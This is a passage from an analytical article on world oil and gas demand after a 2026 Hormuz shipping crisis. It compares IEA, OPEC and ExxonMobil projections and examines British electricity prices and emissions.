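| Total | 250 | 1.3 | 1,700 | 8.7 |

Electric vehicles displace about 1.3% of world oil demand today. In 2035 they would displace almost 9 million barrels a day, close to the Gulf's average daily loss during the 2026 crisis.

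Electric cars are already slowing the growth of oil demand. The 21 million sold in 2025 would save at most 0.28 mb/d, and somewhat less in practice because plug-in hybrids burn some petrol. Oil demand grew by about 0.6 mb/d that year, and would have grown by up to 0.9 mb/d without those cars.

In this estimate, electric vehicles displace another 7.4 mb/d of oil between 2025 and 2035, yet total oil demand in the STEPS ends the period slightly higher. Other uses, including additional driving in petrol and diesel vehicles, must therefore add about 8 mb/d. According to Asianet Newsable, petrochemical feedstocks, aviation and trucks could keep demand growing in the CPS. Consumption of plastics and synthetic fibres rises with income. Airlines have no practical battery for long flights, and alternative fuels cost much more than kerosene.

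Oil demand falls slowly after its peak because, once most new cars are electric, further cuts have to come from ships, aircraft and chemical plants, which are harder to electrify.

Electric cars spread more slowly in the CPS than in the STEPS. In the 2025 edition, their share of sales levels off at around 40% after 2035 in the CPS. In the STEPS it passes 50% in about 2035, Offshore Technology reports. The difference in sales has had little time to affect the fleet by 2035. Electric vehicles use about 200 TWh less electricity that year in the CPS than in the STEPS, which corresponds to about 1 mb/d of oil, while total oil demand differs by nearly 4 mb/d. Most of the gap must come from other assumptions, such as whether governments keep tightening fuel-efficiency standards for petrol cars and trucks. The difference in electric car sales matters much more by 2050, when drivers will have replaced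 nearly all of today's cars.

### Gas

Gas is used mainly to generate electricity, heat buildings, and supply heat and raw material to industry. Demand for gas is least predictable in power generation, because a grid operator can choose each day between gas and other plants. Demand from data centres and the need for evening power favour gas, although a shortage of turbines limits how fast companies can build gas plants.

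Before the war, most analysts expected LNG to become plentiful. Companies were building about 300 bcm of yearly export capacity for completion by 2030, about half of it in the United States. The market at the time was about 560 bcm. In the 2025 edition's CPS, LNG trade grows to 880 bcm in 2035 and 1,020 bcm in 2050. The war has delayed this abundance. Attacks damaged LNG plants in the Gulf, and the IEA says the damage has changed the medium-term outlook.

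Even plentiful LNG may be too expensive to replace coal in Asia. On the assumptions used above, a gas plant's fuel costs as much as a coal plant's when gas is about $6.30 per MBtu. American LNG is unlikely to stay that cheap for long. If gas costs $3.50 in the United States, the fuel for liquefaction adds about $0.50, the liquefaction plant's fee $2.50 and shipping $1.50, which brings the price in Asia to $8. A carbon price, air-quality rules or a city's decision to replace coal boilers could close the gap. Without such policies, LNG exporters depend on customers who cannot use coal instead, and those customers can increasingly choose solar panels with batteries.

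For the next few years, gas demand will depend more on price than on climate policy. If the Gulf LNG plants resume production while the new American ones open, prices could fall far enough to attract buyers in Pakistan, Bangladesh and India. But governments that have run short of LNG in two crises within five years may not want to rely on it even when it is cheap.

### If governments respond further

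The 2026 outlook includes a new projection, the Additional Response Case (ARC), in which the risk to shipping through Hormuz persists and governments protect themselves by electrifying faster, saving more energy and using less imported fuel. The ARC adds these responses to the STEPS, so the difference between the two is an estimate of what a prolonged crisis could change.

| | STEPS | ARC |
|---|---|---|
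| Oil in 2035 | just over 101 mb/d | 97 mb/d |
| Oil in 2050 | about 97 mb/d (2025 edition) | 85 mb/d |
| Gas | – | more than 300 bcm below the STEPS |

Oil demand in 2035 is 4.4 mb/d, or just over 4%, lower than in the STEPS. The gas reduction is about 7% of current world use and five times the shortfall in Gulf deliveries in 2026. The Jerusalem Post reports that electric vehicles displace more than 11 mb/d of oil in this case. If they displace 8.7 mb/d in the STEPS, as estimated above, faster electrification of transport accounts for about half of the extra oil saving. The rest would come from efficiency, heating and industry.

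The change in the Strait of Hormuz is much larger. If the risk to shipping persists, the need for oil flows through the strait falls from 20 mb/d before the crisis to 8.5 mb/d in 2030 and under 2 mb/d in 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). Lower world demand accounts for at most 4.4 mb/d of this drop of more than 18 mb/d. Pipelines to ports outside the strait and producers elsewhere would have to make up the rest. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq are planning such pipelines, but they will take years to build. The Middle East remains the world's largest oil exporter even in this case.

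Most of the adjustment would thus be in how oil reaches its buyers, more than in how much they burn. That part is plausible, since exporters have good reason to build pipelines whatever importers do about electric cars. The cut in demand is less certain, because it requires governments to keep spending on grids and chargers after fuel prices fall, and a surplus in 2027 would test whether they do. Importing countries did make lasting changes after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities largely stopped burning oil for electricity, and carmakers improved fuel economy. Electric cars and solar panels are also much cheaper now than the alternatives to oil were then.

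Birol told Worland that he saw no credible way for energy to return to what it was before the war. That seems right for energy security policy in importing countries. But the STEPS projection for oil has barely moved, so by the agency's own modelling, the policies governments have firmly developed so far don't represent a major change.

### OPEC and ExxonMobil

OPEC raised its forecast for oil demand in 2050 in June 2026, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026). Its previous forecast was 123 million barrels a day. ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, expects demand to level off after 2030 and stay above 100 million barrels a day until 2050, according to its *Global Outlook* (2025).

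| Projection | Oil in 2050 (mb/d) |
|---|---|
| IEA, ARC | 85 |
| IEA, STEPS | about 97 |
| ExxonMobil | above 100 |
| IEA, CPS | 113 |
| OPEC | more than 123 |

OPEC's figures are higher than the IEA's partly because they include some liquids, such as biofuels, that the IEA's outlook lists separately. OPEC starts from about 104 mb/d in 2024, compared with the IEA's 100 mb/d. OPEC's previous forecast added 19 mb/d by 2050 and the CPS adds 13 mb/d, so the gap in growth is 6 mb/d, compared with 10 mb/d in the 2050 totals.

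The rest of the disagreement is mostly about vehicles and policy. In its 2025 outlook, OPEC forecast that vehicles with combustion engines would still make up more than 70% of the world's fleet in 2050. This is hard to reconcile with current sales. If electric cars kept their 2025 share of one in four sales, they would make up about a quarter of the car fleet by the late 2040s, once drivers had replaced today's cars. OPEC's forecast therefore requires the electric share of sales to grow very little, at least for cars.

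OPEC has better grounds for its view of developing countries. People in India and Africa use far less oil than people in rich countries, and they will fly more and buy more plastic as their incomes rise. ExxonMobil makes a similar argument. In a stress test, the company calculated that even if every new car sold worldwide from 2035 were electric, oil demand in 2050 would still be 85 mb/d. The IEA's crisis case, the ARC, gives the same figure from different assumptions. Both results indicate that electric cars alone won't come close to ending the use of oil.

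OPEC and the IEA also disagree about how governments will respond to concerns about energy security. OPEC expects them to support more investment in oil and gas, while in the ARC they reduce imports. Both can be right about different countries. A country with its own oil can become more secure by producing more, but most people live in countries that import oil, and the crisis has hit importers hardest. That favours the IEA's view of demand, although many importers also have their own coal.

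Each organisation has an interest in its own conclusion, and critics on both sides accuse the IEA of bias. ExxonMobil's projection of a plateau is perhaps the most informative, because an oil company that expected strong growth would have every reason to say so.

### Imported gas and British electricity prices

Birol has blamed Britain's high electricity prices on its dependence on imported gas, and recommended that it generate more renewable power. Gas explains much of the wholesale price of power, because a gas plant's offer usually sets it. Researchers at University College London found that gas set the British price about 97% of the time in 2021, when it generated around 40% of the country's electricity.

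The crisis therefore raised British power prices directly. At the European gas price of nearly $16 per MBtu in the second quarter of 2026, fuel for a 50%-efficient gas plant costs about $109 per megawatt-hour of electricity, or £82 at $1.33 to the pound. A year earlier it cost about £62. If gas set the price in 85% of hours, a household using 2.7 MWh a year would pay about £46 a year more.

Britain's problem is that gas sets its power price, whether or not the gas is imported. North Sea gas sells at the same market price as Norwegian pipeline gas and LNG, so drilling for more at home would bring in tax revenue but would hardly make electricity cheaper.

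Renewable generation can break that link in two ways. First, it can push gas plants out of the market altogether in windy or sunny hours. This has gone furthest in Spain, where Ember found that fossil-fuel plants set the price in about three-quarters of hours in 2019 but only about a fifth in the first half of 2025. Second, it can be sold at a fixed price, which Britain guarantees to new wind and solar parks through contracts for difference. When the market price is higher, the owner pays back the difference, which gives consumers some protection from a gas shock.

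How much consumers save depends on that fixed price. The gas rows in the table add £22 for carbon, assuming £60 a tonne, and leave out the cost of building the plant. The contract prices are rounded figures from auctions in early 2026, in 2024 money.

| Source of electricity | Cost (£ per MWh) |
|---|---|
| Existing gas plant, gas price of mid-2025 | 84 |
| Existing gas plant, gas price of mid-2026 | 104 |
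| New offshore wind | about 91 |
| New onshore wind | about 72 |
| New solar | about 65 |

Solar and onshore wind are cheaper than gas in both years. Offshore wind, which Britain is counting on most, is cheaper only at the crisis price, so it protects consumers against the next shock but would not have lowered their bills much in a calm year like 2025. Without the carbon cost, a government policy, running an existing gas plant at 2025 prices would have been cheaper than any of the new renewables. That comparison ignores the damage from emissions and assumes that the country already has enough gas plants. Many of its existing plants are old.

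Critics of Birol's remedy point out that wholesale electricity makes up only about two-fifths of a British household's electricity bill. Networks account for roughly another quarter, and the rest covers policy levies, suppliers' costs and tax. A 10% fall in the wholesale price therefore lowers the bill by about 4%.

Renewables raise some of these other costs. Many wind farms are in Scotland, far from the largest cities, and the power lines south are often full. When they are, the grid operator pays wind farms to stop and gas plants in England to start, which costs well over £1 billion a year, or around £5 per megawatt-hour consumed. The regulator, Ofgem, has approved £28 billion of spending on gas and electricity networks for 2026–2031. It estimated that this would add £108 to the average household's yearly energy bill by 2031 but also save about £80, largely because less cheap wind power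 would be wasted with better lines.

Levies also pay for older wind and solar parks, whose contracts date from when the technology cost far more. Those contracts will expire whether or not Britain builds anything new, so their cost is a poor argument against today's cheaper projects. In April 2026 the government moved most of the cost of one such scheme from household bills to general taxation, which lowered bills but didn't make the electricity cheaper to produce.

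Gas best explains why British prices jump, and Birol is right that domestic renewables reduce that risk. Renewables do less to lower Britain's high bills in normal years, because those bills also depend on what Britain pays for offshore wind, how soon it builds the transmission lines from Scotland, and whether billpayers or taxpayers cover the cost of past subsidies.

### Emissions and warming

The world's carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, according to the 2026 outlook. A fall in 2026 looks likely because people are using less oil and gas. Burning fossil fuels releases around 38 billion tonnes a year, and a drop in oil use of 1.1 million barrels a day avoids about 170 million tonnes, or 0.5% of that total.

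Switching from gas to coal cancels some of the oil saving. Each 10 bcm of gas that power companies replace with coal adds about 26 million tonnes, so they would have to replace around 65 bcm to cancel the whole saving. That is roughly all the gas lost from the Gulf, and buyers replaced much of that gas with LNG from elsewhere.

However, a 0.5% fall caused by a shortage is weak evidence of a lasting peak. If the strait reopens and oil becomes cheap in 2027, demand could recover and push emissions above their 2025 level. Whether 2025 remains the record depends mostly on coal, the largest source of emissions, and therefore on how much solar and wind power China builds.

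A peak in fossil fuel use would not stop the warming. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so temperature depends on the total that people have emitted. Each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45C. If emissions stayed at 38 billion tonnes a year until 2100, they would total about 2,800 billion tonnes and add nearly 1.3C to the roughly 1.4C of warming so far. That would bring warming to about 2.7C, leaving aside other gases and deforestation.

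The IEA's results are in the same range. Headwaters Wire reports warming of 2.5C to 2.9C on current or stated policies, while Evans reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4C this century. Evans's figure may include the ARC, which would explain why it is just below the range for the two main scenarios.

The ARC is unlikely to lower warming by much more than that. Cutting 4.4 million barrels a day of oil and 300 billion cubic metres of gas avoids about 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 3% of current emissions. The reduction would be smaller if coal plants supplied some of the extra electricity. It grows after 2035 as oil use keeps falling, but the world would still burn 85 million barrels a day in 2050.
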